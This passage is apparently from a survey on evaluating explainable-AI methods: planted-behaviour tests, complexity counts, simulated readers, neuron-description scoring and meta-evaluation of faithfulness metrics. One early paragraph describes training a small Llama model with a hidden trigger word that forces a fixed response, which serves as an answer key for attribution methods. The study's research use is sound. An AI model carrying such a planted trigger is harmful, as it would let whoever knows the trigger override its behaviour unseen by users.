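| Method | Handwritten network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values (by sampling) | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 |
| LIME | 0.179 | 0.253 |

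Sampled Shapley values clearly outperformed Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on the handwritten network, but did about as well as them on the trained one, given the variation between runs. Lee and colleagues suspect that the handwritten network blocked the signals those two methods follow, while the trained network spread the same behaviour over many neurons. The trained networks also learned the task imperfectly, so the answer key describes them less accurately.

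The evidence from *FunnyBirds* is mixed. Hesse and colleagues' results hardly changed when they used more realistic backgrounds and textures. They also found that a method that explains by comparing parts of images often matches unrelated parts, which agrees with an earlier study with people. But the methods ranked differently on different types of network, even with the same birds. The researchers recommend using planted tests alongside benchmarks on natural images.

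Lee and colleagues also planted a behaviour in a real language model by training a small version of Meta's Llama to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. They made two versions, one of which obeyed the trigger more reliably but lost more of its other abilities. Five attribution methods ranked in the same order on both versions, but their scores differed. The best method, which deletes each word in turn, scored a perfect 1.00 on the more reliable version and 0.08 on the other. The low score could mean that the method fails on the version closer to an ordinary model, or that the trigger word didn't fully control that version's response, in which case the answer key was wrong.

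## Measuring how well an explanation can be understood without human readers

A correct explanation is of little use to a reader who can't follow it. A decision tree with 5,000 branches may describe a model exactly, but nobody could use it to work out a prediction. Researchers also want automated metrics for how easy an explanation is to understand. Some metrics count the parts of the explanation, and others use a second model as the reader and measure what it can do with the explanation.

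### Counting parts and steps

The oldest of these metrics are counts, and they mostly apply to readable models. For a weighted sum, a program counts the features with nonzero weights. For a decision tree, which reaches a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, it counts the branches or measures the depth, which is the largest number of questions needed for any prediction. For a set of rules, it counts the rules and the conditions in each one.

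Counts take very little computation. A training program can also use them as a penalty to look for a model that is both accurate and small. But a smaller model is often less accurate, so whoever sets the penalty needs to know which counts reflect a reader's effort. Penalising the wrong count can reduce accuracy without making the model easier to understand.

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested a count of the operations a computer performs to get a model's output for one input. The count applies to several types of model. In a decision tree, each question takes three operations: looking up a value, comparing it with a threshold and checking whether the branch has ended. In one of their trees, an input that reached its answer at a depth of 5 took 17 operations, and one that reached it at a depth of 10 took 32. The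 count therefore reflects the work of following one prediction rather than the size of the whole tree.

Researchers asked 1,000 people online to work out the output of a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) and a very small neural network, and then to say what each model would answer after a small change to one input value. They analysed the responses of the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried to answer correctly. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time on each task and 25% of the time on both.

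| Model | Worked out the output | Predicted the output after a change | Got both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Participants took longer when a model needed more operations, but the number of operations clearly predicted their accuracy only for decision trees. No neural network needed the same number of operations as any logistic regression, so the study can't separate the effect of the count from that of the model type. Participants consistently failed on the largest neural networks, which needed more than about 100 operations, and some spent over half an hour on one.

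*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared several kinds of complexity in one type of model, the rule set. The rules described the food preferences of imaginary aliens, so participants could not answer from prior knowledge. For example, an alien might want dairy or vegetables when it is grumpy and the weather is rainy. A second version used the same logic for the aliens' medicines. Participants worked out what to recommend, checked a given recommendation, or said whether changing one condition would affect it.

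The table shows how many seconds each addition to the rules added to the average correct answer.

| Addition | Medicines | Food |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more item in each rule's outcome | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more repetition of the relevant conditions | 1.9 | 0.9 |

A new concept is a combination of conditions that the rules use as a unit, such as "rough weather" for "windy and either rainy or snowing". New concepts slowed people the most. Length had statistically clear effects in only one of the two versions, and repetition had no statistically clear effect in either. Yet researchers who train rule sets have often penalised overlap between rules, which is a form of repetition.

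People were 13 seconds faster in the medicine task and 8 seconds faster in the food task when the rules spelled out the whole combination each time than when they defined it once under a name. Lage and colleagues had expected the named definitions to save time, but separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan.

The large effect of new concepts may be partly due to how the experiments were designed. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), a longer account of the experiments, explains that participants had to work through every new concept to reach the answer but could skip rules that didn't apply. An extra concept therefore always added a step, but participants could often ignore an extra rule.

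None of these additions clearly affected accuracy, probably because participants had been told to put accuracy before speed. Lage and colleagues also analysed only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, excluding the rest mainly for failing the practice questions. The results therefore describe people who were already fairly comfortable with logical rules, and complexity might cause more errors among other people.

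### When a simpler model did not help

A count, such as the number of features a model uses, can predict how well people understand the model without predicting whether they make better decisions with it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model used two or eight features, and its weights were either visible or hidden. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

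People were best at predicting the output of the two-feature model with visible weights, as one would expect from counting features. But they followed its predictions no more closely than those of the eight-feature model with hidden weights, even though they would have done better on average by copying either model.

Visible weights also made one kind of mistake harder to catch. The models added $350,000 for each bathroom, so they overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who couldn't. The difference almost disappeared in the fourth experiment when people saw a note that the apartment was unusual. This suggests that the weights had distracted people from the apartment.

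People did worst at predicting the model when they could see all eight weights, even worse than when the weights were hidden. The number of features can't explain this, because it was the same in both cases. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that designers should test their intuitions about simplicity on users.

Counts also don't work for comparing explanations of different forms. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that an example can contain far more information than a feature. "Your application resembles this one, which the bank also refused" counts as one item but requires the reader to take in a whole application, while a list of three features counts as three items and takes a few seconds to read. Counting operations avoids this problem for models that people can compute by hand, but heat maps and prose involve no calculation to count.

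### Simulated readers

A simulated reader can work with any form of explanation that a program can process. In the basic design, a second model tries to predict the first model's outputs, once with the explanations and once without them:

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

Suppose a reader predicts 70% of a bank's decisions correctly from the applications alone and 85% when it also has the explanations. The gain is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the first score matters because some models are easy to predict without explanations. If the bank approves 95% of applicants, a reader that always answers "approved" will be right 95% of the time, however bad the explanations are.

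*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) extended this design to other questions that an explanation might help to answer, using tests called SimEvals. The researcher chooses the question people will have to answer and the information they will see. A program then generates many examples of that information, each with the correct answer, and trains a separate reader for each type of explanation. The score is the reader's accuracy on new examples.

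They tried three questions: what the model would predict, whether its output would rise if a certain feature increased, and whether its training data contained a particular fault. In the faulty data, the age of 10% of the high earners had been overwritten with the average age, 38, as can happen when software fills in missing values. For the second and third questions, the examples came from many different models, so the reader couldn't succeed by memorising a single model.

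Chen and colleagues compared the simulated readers with people, using results from an earlier study by Hase and Bansal for the first question and running online studies for the other two. They assigned 20 people to each type of explanation. Participants practised on 15 cases with feedback and then answered 15 more without it. The table gives the simulated reader's accuracy in the condition with the most data.

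| Question | Explanation | Simulated reader | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will the model predict? | LIME | 100% | 82% |
| | Anchors | 94% | 76% |
| | None | 89% | 71% |
| Will the output rise? | LIME | 100% | 69% |
| | SHAP | 65% | 41% |
| | Additive model | 64% | 46% |
| | None | 60% | 49% |
| Is the data faulty? | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
| | Additive model | 100% | 64% |
| | LIME | 76% | 48% |
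| | None | 67% | 41% |

The Anchors method gives a rule sufficient for the prediction. An additive model is readable and adds up a separate curve for each feature. LIME did best on the second question and worst of the three explanations on the third, so a single ranking of explanation methods would have been wrong for one of those questions.

LIME and SHAP differ on the second question because their numbers measure different things. LIME's weights describe the model's behaviour near the case, so a positive weight suggests that raising the feature will raise the output. A positive SHAP value means that the feature's current value raised the output compared with a reference. It doesn't show what would happen if the value increased further.

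Large gaps between simulated readers matched large gaps between people, but small ones did not. On the second question, SHAP raised the simulated reader's accuracy from 60% to 65%, while people scored lower with SHAP than with no explanation. Neither difference is statistically reliable. The simulated readers were also far more accurate than people throughout, so their scores can't predict how well people will do. Chen and colleagues recommend using SimEvals to choose which explanations to test in a human study, not to replace the study. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, agrees that replacing human studies isn't yet realistic, because cognitive biases and other human factors also affect decisions.

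The readers can also help researchers decide how many cases to show participants. On the third question, a reader with SHAP explanations was right 63% of the time when it saw one person's data, 84% with ten people's and almost always with 100. Chen and colleagues concluded that participants would need to see many cases at once, so they used scatter plots to show them the explanations for 1,000 people.

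### When the explanation gives away the answer

Leakage occurs when an explanation helps a reader predict the output without explaining it. For example, "The model rates this review as negative because the review is negative" allows a perfect prediction but doesn't identify which words mattered. Leakage can also be less obvious. LIME's weights come from the model's own outputs, so they may largely reveal the prediction. A reader trained on thousands of examples can even learn an arbitrary code, for instance that explanations with highlighted punctuation always go with one answer.

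Hase and colleagues proposed a correction in 2020 called leakage-adjusted simulatability. To test explanations that language models write for their own answers, they trained another language model, the reader, to predict the answer from the question alone, the explanation alone or both. An item counts as leaking if the reader can predict the answer from the explanation alone. The score is the average of the gain on leaking items and the gain on non-leaking items, with equal weight for each group.

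Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. Giving the reader the explanations raises its accuracy by 0.25 on those 80 items and lowers it by 0.05 on the other 20.

raw gain = (80 × 0.25 + 20 × (−0.05)) / 100 = 0.19

adjusted gain = (0.25 + (−0.05)) / 2 = 0.10

The raw gain is high mainly because most explanations leak. The adjusted gain is lower because the 20 items on which the explanations did slight harm now count for half the score. The correction keeps the leaking items because a good explanation can also leak. If a model calls a review negative because of the word "dreadful", an explanation consisting of that word is correct, and anyone could guess the answer from it.

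Equal weighting makes the adjusted score sensitive to the smaller group. In the example, each non-leaking item counts four times as much as each leaking one. A fall of 0.05 on 20 items means that the reader answered one fewer item correctly with the explanations than without them. If the reader had answered one more of those items correctly with the explanations, the adjusted gain would have been 0.125 instead of 0.10, while the raw gain would have risen only from 0.19 to 0.20. If 98 of the 100 explanations leaked, half of the score would depend on two items.

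Pruthi and colleagues (2022) avoided leakage differently. They treated the model being explained as a teacher and trained a second model, the student, to imitate it. The student saw explanations only during training and was tested on new inputs without them, so the explanations could not leak the teacher's answers. If a student trained only on the teacher's answers matches the teacher on 80% of new reviews, and one also shown which words mattered matches it on 86%, the explanations score 0.06. Pruthi and colleagues compared many attribution methods on text classification and question answering, and the results were moderately to highly consistent across types of student.

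This design measures how much the explanations teach the student about the model in general. An accurate explanation of an unusual case adds little to the score, because what the student learns from it seldom applies to other inputs. The score also depends on how many examples the student gets. With enough of the teacher's answers, the student may learn to imitate the teacher without explanations, and then even good explanations won't improve the score.

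A student's ability to imitate the model is different from its ability to get the right answer. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models solved tasks better when their prompts included written explanations. Explanations written by another language model often helped on classification tasks, and some of the benefit remained when the researchers replaced them with explanations from other examples. An explanation can therefore improve a reader's answers without being about the case it accompanies, so better answers are weak evidence that the reader understands a particular model.

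### Scoring descriptions of neurons

Language models can read prose, so researchers also use them as simulated readers for descriptions of a model's parts. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. A neuron is a small unit inside the model whose activation, a single number, is high for some words and low for others. The method has three steps:

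1. GPT-4 reads passages that show the neuron's activation on each word and writes a short description, such as "words about weather".
2. GPT-4 then gets the description and new passages, without the activations, and predicts the activation on each word.
3. A program computes the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Here is an invented example with two competing descriptions of the same neuron.

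| | The | storm | hit | Paris | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | |
| Predicted from "words about weather" | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Predicted from "violent events" | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0.76 |

The description "words about weather" scores higher, but both descriptions score well because the neuron responds most strongly to a word that fits both. To separate them clearly, a program would need sentences about gentle rain and about wars in fine weather. In the OpenAI study, over 1,000 neurons, less than 1% of the total, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. A low score can mean that the description is wrong, that the neuron responds to several unrelated things, or that GPT-4 made poor predictions from a good description.

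Predicting a number for every word takes a lot of compute when a model has millions of features to describe. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues proposed tests that need less. In one, the reader only predicts whether each passage as a whole activates the feature. In another, the reader is given passages with some words highlighted and predicts whether those words activated the feature. If half of the examples are genuine, random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

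In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested the descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons more strictly. They checked whether each neuron responded to all texts that fitted its description and to no others, which penalises descriptions that are too broad or too narrow. They also changed the neurons' activations to see whether this affected how the model handled the concept in the description. Even the descriptions with the highest scores had many errors, and the neurons had little or no effect on the model's use of the concept. A description can therefore predict a neuron's activations on selected passages without explaining what the neuron does in the model.

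*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that choices in the scoring pipeline account for most of the variation in the descriptions' scores, so two studies that use different pipelines may give different scores to equally good descriptions.

### Simulated readers for written explanations

Some systems now use a language model to answer users' questions about another model by running explanation methods such as SHAP and turning the results into prose. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated reader for testing such answers and a system called FAX, which checks the claims in its own draft before it replies.

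The 41 test cases use three models trained to play Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. One model favours diamonds, another collects as many items as possible, and the third avoids attacking monsters. Each case consists of a model, a situation in the game and a question, such as why the model is making a pickaxe instead of a sword.

To score an explanation, a language model reads it and writes five predictions. Each one describes a change to the situation and what the game-playing model should do afterwards. For instance, if the explanation says that the game-playing model makes a pickaxe in order to gather iron, that model should do something else when there is no iron. A program makes each change, runs the game-playing model and checks what it does. The score is the share of correct predictions. The language model therefore writes the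 tests but doesn't decide whether the explanation passes, and an explanation can't score well just by revealing what the game-playing model did in the original situation.

FAX scored 0.46, and the best alternative, a display of raw results from explanation tools, scored 0.20. A version of FAX that wrote its answers without checking them scored 0.17, but it did as well as FAX when a language model rated the answers for fluency, relevance and informativeness. Another version, which reviewed and rewrote its draft without running any tests, scored 0.18, so FAX's advantage didn't come from the rewriting.

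But the comparison favours FAX, because FAX checks its claims the same way the metric tests them, by changing the situation and running the model. Pham and colleagues found a similar bias in tests that remove words from text. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't give the unchecked version the same number of extra runs of the model, so some of FAX's advantage may come from the additional information rather than from checking particular claims.

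Prior knowledge can also raise the score. Kim and colleagues ran a similar test on models that predict diabetes, bad loans and repeat offending. The reader predicted whether a change to the input would raise or lower the model's output, so guessing would score 0.5. A language model that explained these models without access to them scored 0.74, and FAX scored 0.70. The language model's training data probably linked high blood glucose to diabetes, for example, and the diabetes model had learned the same link. When the researchers removed the most important feature from each dataset and retrained the models, the language model's score for explaining the repeat offending model without access fell from 0.78 to 0.54. The average score for FAX stayed about the same.

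This problem arises partly because the score is the reader's accuracy with the explanation, rather than how much the explanation improves that accuracy. Subtracting the reader's accuracy without an explanation would remove some of the effect of its prior knowledge. The Crafter models' unusual goals also limit this effect, since general knowledge of the game doesn't reveal which of the three models is playing.

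Each explanation is also tested differently, because the predictions come from its own claims. "The model drinks when it is thirsty" may pass all of its tests while leaving out nearly everything about the model, whereas a detailed account of the model's strategy makes many more claims that could fail. Kim and colleagues therefore report informativeness next to the score, and suggest also testing every explanation on the same set of situations. They did not test whether higher-scoring explanations helped people predict the models better.

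### Judges trained to copy human ratings

A model can also learn to predict which explanations people like. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people to rate explanations of image classifiers, generated with 20 different methods. The questions included whether an explanation was easy to understand and whether it matched how the participant would have explained the class. They then trained a small network to predict the ratings and called the resulting metric the PASTA-score.

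The network gets a numerical summary of the explanation from a model that can process both images and text. For a heat map, this model is given the photograph with the map laid over it, and for a list of concepts, such as "wings" or "beak", it is given a sentence containing them. The PASTA-score can therefore compare heat maps with lists of concepts, even though the two have no common parts to count.

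However, the network receives only the explanation and the class label. If two classifiers label a photograph "dog" and come with the same heat map, both maps get the same score, even if one classifier relied on the dog and the other on its lead. The PASTA-score therefore measures plausibility. A simulated reader also receives only the explanation and the input, but its predictions can be checked against the classifier, whereas a prediction of what people will like can be checked only against people's judgements.

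The network often failed to predict participants' ratings. On whether an explanation matched the participant's own, the best version's agreement with the most common human rating was 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Individual participants scored 0.85 on the same measure, although this is slightly inflated because their own ratings helped determine the most common one. On ease of understanding, the network scored 0.24 and individual participants scored 0.73. The network was tested on images and explanation methods that were not in its training data. This is a demanding test, but a researcher with a new method would use the network in the same situation.

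Kazmierczak and colleagues tried using the score to choose and improve explanations. When they picked the highest-scoring of several heat maps for each photograph, average faithfulness hardly changed (0.063, compared with 0.058 for all the maps). They then altered RISE, the method that covers random parts of a photograph, to use the PASTA-score as well as the classifier's output. When it used only the PASTA-score, the predicted human rating for one photograph rose from 4.13 to 4.32 out of 5, but faithfulness fell from 0.098 to 0.033. The new heat map highlighted some irrelevant areas and missed some relevant ones. On a second photograph, the rating rose and faithfulness barely changed. Two photographs can't show how often faithfulness falls, but nothing in the PASTA-score would prevent it, because the score contains no information about what the classifier used.

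## How the metrics themselves are tested

Researchers judge a metric by its reliability and validity, standards that psychologists developed for personality and intelligence tests. A metric is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. For example, if a bank scored applicants by the number of letters in their names, the score would be perfectly reliable but would not be a valid measure of credit risk.

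A metric's validity is hard to test directly. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* that nobody can confirm an explanation's score without knowing the correct explanation, and that a trained model may not use even the features planted in its data. In one example, they trained a classifier on digits pasted onto photographs and scored three explanation methods with different faithfulness metrics. The simplest method, a map of the model's sensitivity to each pixel, came first on one metric and last on another.

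Researchers therefore test metrics indirectly. They check whether a metric's scores are stable, whether it gives bad explanations worse scores, and whether its scores agree with human judgements and with other metrics for the same quality.

### Consistency between images

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied an idea of reliability from psychological testing. The metric scores several explanation methods on each image. If it is reliable, the same methods should score best from image to image.

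They used a small classifier that labelled 86% of the test photographs in CIFAR-10 correctly. They compared four explanation methods and an edge detector, which ignores the model. One metric was a deletion test that removed up to 100 of a photograph's 1,024 pixels, most important first, and averaged the falls in the model's confidence. The other was a version of faithfulness correlation that changes one pixel at a time. To measure agreement between images, they used a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

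alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if the methods rank in the same order on every image and 0 if the rankings agree no more than random ones would. If they disagree half as much as random rankings, alpha is 0.5. Researchers often treat rankings with an alpha below 0.65 as unreliable.

| Metric | Average colour, with edge detector | Average colour, without it | Random colours, with edge detector | Random colours, without it |
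|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, 20 pixels | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Deletion, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

No version of either metric reached 0.65. The highest value was 0.48, partly because the edge detector nearly always ranked low, which made the rankings look more alike. Among the real explanation methods, the highest value was 0.37.

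These figures matter most to someone who wants to choose between explanations of a single photograph. The average scores over 10,000 photographs were very precise, so the metric could still show which method did better overall. Low agreement also doesn't always mean that the metric is unreliable, because one method may really be better for frogs and another for ships. Tomsett and colleagues could not separate these causes, since every score depends on the model, the explanation method and the metric. They present their results, which come from one small classifier, as an illustration that such metrics can be unreliable.

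A metric that removes nothing may do better. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) applied the same statistic to metrics that score heat maps of mosaics. A mosaic joins four photographs, for example two of tabby cats and two of sports cars. When a method explains the class "tabby", its positive attributions should fall on the cats and any negative ones on the cars. Precision is the share of the positive attribution that falls on the cats. Specificity is the share of the attribution on the cars that is negative.

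With a large classifier, alpha for precision was 0.88 on the cats and cars and 0.71 on 10,000 mosaics covering all the ImageNet classes. With a smaller classifier, it stayed below 0.6. The two studies used different classifiers and explanation methods, so the mosaics may not be the only reason for the higher values. Fresz and colleagues also found that their metrics, though each fairly reliable, ranked the methods differently. B-cos, a type of network built to produce its own explanations, had high precision but a specificity near zero, because it produced hardly any negative attributions. High reliability doesn't establish validity, since a map that marked a single pixel on a cat would get perfect precision.

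Both studies also tested whether some images are hard for every method to explain. If so, an image that scores low under one method should score low under the others. Tomsett and colleagues found average correlations between methods of 0.13 to 0.67, depending on the metric. Fresz and colleagues found that most correlations were below 0.8, though some came close to 1 on mosaics of two similar breeds of mountain dog, where all the methods did badly. Outside such cases, a low score for one explanation is weak evidence that the image is hard to explain.

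Scores also depend on the dataset. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino et al., 2026) used 32 datasets to score LIME, SHAP and a method that removes one feature at a time. It compared cases that every model got right with cases that every model got wrong. Explanation quality did not always follow the models' accuracy, and seemed to depend mainly on the complexity of the dataset and the distribution of its features. Some of this dependence is built into the formulas. The paper's complexity metric measures how evenly an explanation spreads importance over the features, and its maximum is the natural logarithm of the number of features. That is 1.39 for 4 features and 7.48 for 1,776, so a score of 1.3 is close to the maximum with 4 features but far below it with 1,776.

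### Whether a metric recognises a bad explanation

MetaQuantus, a framework by Hedström and colleagues for testing metrics, sets two requirements. A metric's score should hardly move when a tiny change to the input or the model leaves the prediction the same, and it should change clearly when a large change disrupts the prediction. A metric that gave every explanation a score of 0.7 would meet the first requirement but be useless, because it would fail the second. A random number generator would fail the first.

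The framework changes only the input and the model, because a program can check how much those changes affect the prediction without known correct explanations to compare against. However, a metric might respond sensibly to both kinds of change and still measure the wrong thing. This could happen, for example, with a program that measures how concentrated a heat map is but not whether the map matches the model.

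Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, proposed a more direct test. They assumed that an attribution from a real explanation method is nearly always more faithful than a list of random numbers. For each model and dataset, they made 8,000 pairs of one real and one random attribution for the same text. They measured the share of pairs in which each metric gave the real attribution a better score, and called this the metric's diagnosticity.

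The table shows averages over three collections of film reviews and news articles. The last column gives the average number of model runs needed to score one explanation.

| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, simpler network | Runs of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 77% | 76% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 74% | 75% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73% | 75% | 87 |
| Correlation of importance with output | 67% | 71% | 87 |
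| Share of words to delete before the answer changes | 68% | 64% | 39 |
| Whether deleting the top word changes the answer | 8% | 10% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which did well and took little compute. The 8% in the last row is much worse than guessing, mostly because ties count as failures. Deleting one word seldom changes a model's answer, so the real and random attributions usually both score zero. Suppose a metric ties on 88 of 100 pairs, scores the real attribution higher on 8 and scores the random one higher on 4. Its diagnosticity is 8%, although it is right on two-thirds of the 12 pairs that aren't ties. Such a metric is uninformative for a single text but might still work as an average over many.

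Chan and colleagues' assumption need not hold perfectly. They prove that if the real attribution in each pair is more faithful than the random one with a probability above 95%, the estimated diagnosticity is off by less than 5 percentage points. The test is still easy, because researchers usually want to compare two real methods, which differ much less than a real method and random numbers. It may also favour some metrics. One of the six methods that supplied the real attributions measures a word's importance by deleting it, as comprehensiveness does.

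Random text is a poor comparison for an explanation in words because any reader could spot it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, instead make two versions of a language model that give the same answer for different reasons. For example, they edit one version to treat Berlin as the capital of France and the other to treat London as the capital. Asked whether Paris is the capital, both should answer no. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital" is then faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second, though it is just as fluent as "No, because London is the capital".

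Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics on four tasks, including counting objects and answering questions in several steps. All seven often failed to do better than chance at picking the faithful explanation. Metrics that gave a graded score did better than those that gave only a yes or no. The test works only if the edit changes how the model reaches its answer. In the main experiments, the researchers made the edit by putting the new fact in the prompt and wrote the explanations to match it. If a model ignored the new fact and answered in some other way, there would be no faithful explanation for the metric to pick.

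### Agreement among faithfulness metrics

If two metrics both measure faithfulness, they should rank explanations in a similar order. In early work, Tomsett and colleagues compared their deletion test with single-pixel correlation across photographs and found correlations between the two of only 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the explanation method. Even two versions of the deletion test that differed only in the replacement colour had correlations of 0.57 to 0.77. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) reports that the M4 benchmark of 2023 showed more broadly that common faithfulness metrics correlate weakly and can rank methods in contradictory ways.

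Some disagreements have simple causes. Tomsett and colleagues also ran the deletion test in reverse, removing the least important pixels first. In this version, the model's confidence should fall slowly if the explanation is good. SHAP did well in the normal order but worse than random in reverse, while the edge detector was one of the two best methods in reverse. SHAP gives negative values to pixels that count against the predicted class, and the reversed test removed the most negative pixels first, although these may matter a great deal. The replacement colour also contributed, because painting a flat area with the average colour removes little information, which favours any method that ignores flat areas and highlights edges.

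More recent evidence is more encouraging. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 explanation methods and 17 metrics to four models across eight datasets. The models classified documents, labelled the entries on forms and receipts, or answered questions about a page. Five faithfulness metrics correlated strongly with one another: two deletion tests, sufficiency, faithfulness correlation and the related faithfulness estimate. A sixth, sensitivity-n, correlated moderately with these, at about 0.5 to 0.65.

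Infidelity and monotonicity did not correlate with the other metrics because each gave nearly the same score most of the time, not because they measured a different aspect of faithfulness. In this study, monotonicity was a yes-or-no test of whether the model's output rises steadily as a program adds features in order of importance. One small dip is enough to fail, so the score was usually zero. Infidelity gave almost the same score to all but two of the methods. Saifullah and colleagues consider both metrics unsuitable for their setting, though they are not necessarily unsuitable in others. The metric that Chan and colleagues call monotonicity is a correlation, not a yes-or-no test, and it was among the better ones in their study.

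The results of *DocXEval* don't contradict those of Tomsett and colleagues. *DocXEval* compared rankings based on averages over whole datasets, which cancel out much of the variation between individual cases. For each type of input, it also tested several replacements, such as a blank word or an average image, and kept those that reduced the model's accuracy least, on the grounds that a larger drop probably meant the altered inputs were unfamiliar to the model.

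However, the metrics that agreed also used the same replacements and grouped the features in the same way. If a replacement causes a misleading drop in the output, it can distort all their scores at once, and their agreement would then not be evidence that they are valid. The explanation methods that remove features also used these replacements, and one of them, Occlusion, ranked best for faithfulness. Its lead may partly reflect this overlap, since Pham and colleagues found that a method can have an advantage when it and the metric remove words in the same way. Repeating the comparison with different replacements would show how much the agreement depends on the choice of replacement.

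### Improving one metric and measuring the others

Two metrics can agree on existing explanations and then separate once someone tries to improve one of them. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, tested this on chains of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. They used six metrics in their experiments. Four of these alter the written reasoning:

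- **Early answering** cuts the reasoning short.
- **Filler token** replaces it with meaningless symbols, such as dots.
- **Adding mistake** inserts an error and lets the model continue from there.
- **Paraphrasing** rewords the first part without changing its meaning.

For the first three metrics, the model's answer should change if the reasoning mattered, while for paraphrasing it should stay the same. The fifth metric uses Shapley values to check whether the same parts of the question influenced the reasoning and the answer. The sixth alters the model instead of the text. It trains the model to forget the knowledge in one step of the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes.

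In the FaithMATE experiment, a model writes several chains of thought for each question, and one metric scores them. The researchers then train the model either to copy the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one, and evaluate the trained model with the other metrics. They use three fairly small open models, with science questions and logic puzzles.

Training on one of the four text-altering metrics improved another of the four in 45 of 72 comparisons on the science questions and 51 of 72 on the logic puzzles. If the metrics were unrelated, about half the comparisons would show an improvement by chance, so the metrics are related but not interchangeable. The results also varied with the questions, as training on the adding-mistake metric improved the other three in only 7 of 18 comparisons on science but 14 of 18 on logic.

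Training on the adding mistake metric made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases. This is probably because adding mistake rewards a model for changing its answer when the text changes, while paraphrasing rewards it for keeping the same answer. A model that becomes more sensitive to every change in its reasoning will therefore improve on the first metric and get worse on the second. Ideally, it would respond only to changes in meaning, but neither metric can test that on its own.

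The metric based on forgetting was the more dependable training target. Training on it improved the text-altering metrics in 24 of 30 comparisons on science and 23 of 25 on logic. Training on a text-altering metric improved the forgetting score in 40 of 48 cases, but the size of the improvement varied widely.

Sun and colleagues state that they measured how far the metrics agree, not whether they are valid. They attribute most of the gains that several metrics shared to reasoning that became more consistent with the model's answer. In their example, a model correctly chose a spa trip as good for health before training, although its reasoning said that a spa trip might not improve health much. After training, the reasoning supported the answer. But reasoning can be consistent with an answer without having produced it, so a shared gain doesn't prove that the reasoning became more faithful.

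### Agreement with people's ratings

Liedeker and colleagues compared seven common metrics for counterfactual explanations with the opinions of 167 people. They trained models on three public datasets to predict whether a mushroom is poisonous, which of seven levels of obesity a person has, and whether a patient has heart disease. They used one method to generate all the counterfactuals, sorted these into groups with similar metric scores, and drew from every group to get 30 explanations about mushrooms, 30 about obesity and 25 about heart disease.

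In the formulas below, x is the original case, x′ is the counterfactual, and C is the set of features that differ between them.

| Metric | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Number of features in C | How many features change |
| Proximity | Sum of the absolute differences between x and x′ | The total size of the changes |
| Closeness | Average distance from x′ to its 5 nearest training cases | How closely x′ resembles real cases (lower is closer) |
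| Diversity | Average of 1 − NMI over all pairs of features in C | How unrelated the changed features are |
| Oracle score | P₁ × P₂ | Whether a second model also puts x′ in the new class |
| Trust score | d(other) / d(new) | Whether x′ is nearer to its new class than to any other |
| Completeness | S(C and T) / S(T) | Whether the changes involve the features that matter most |

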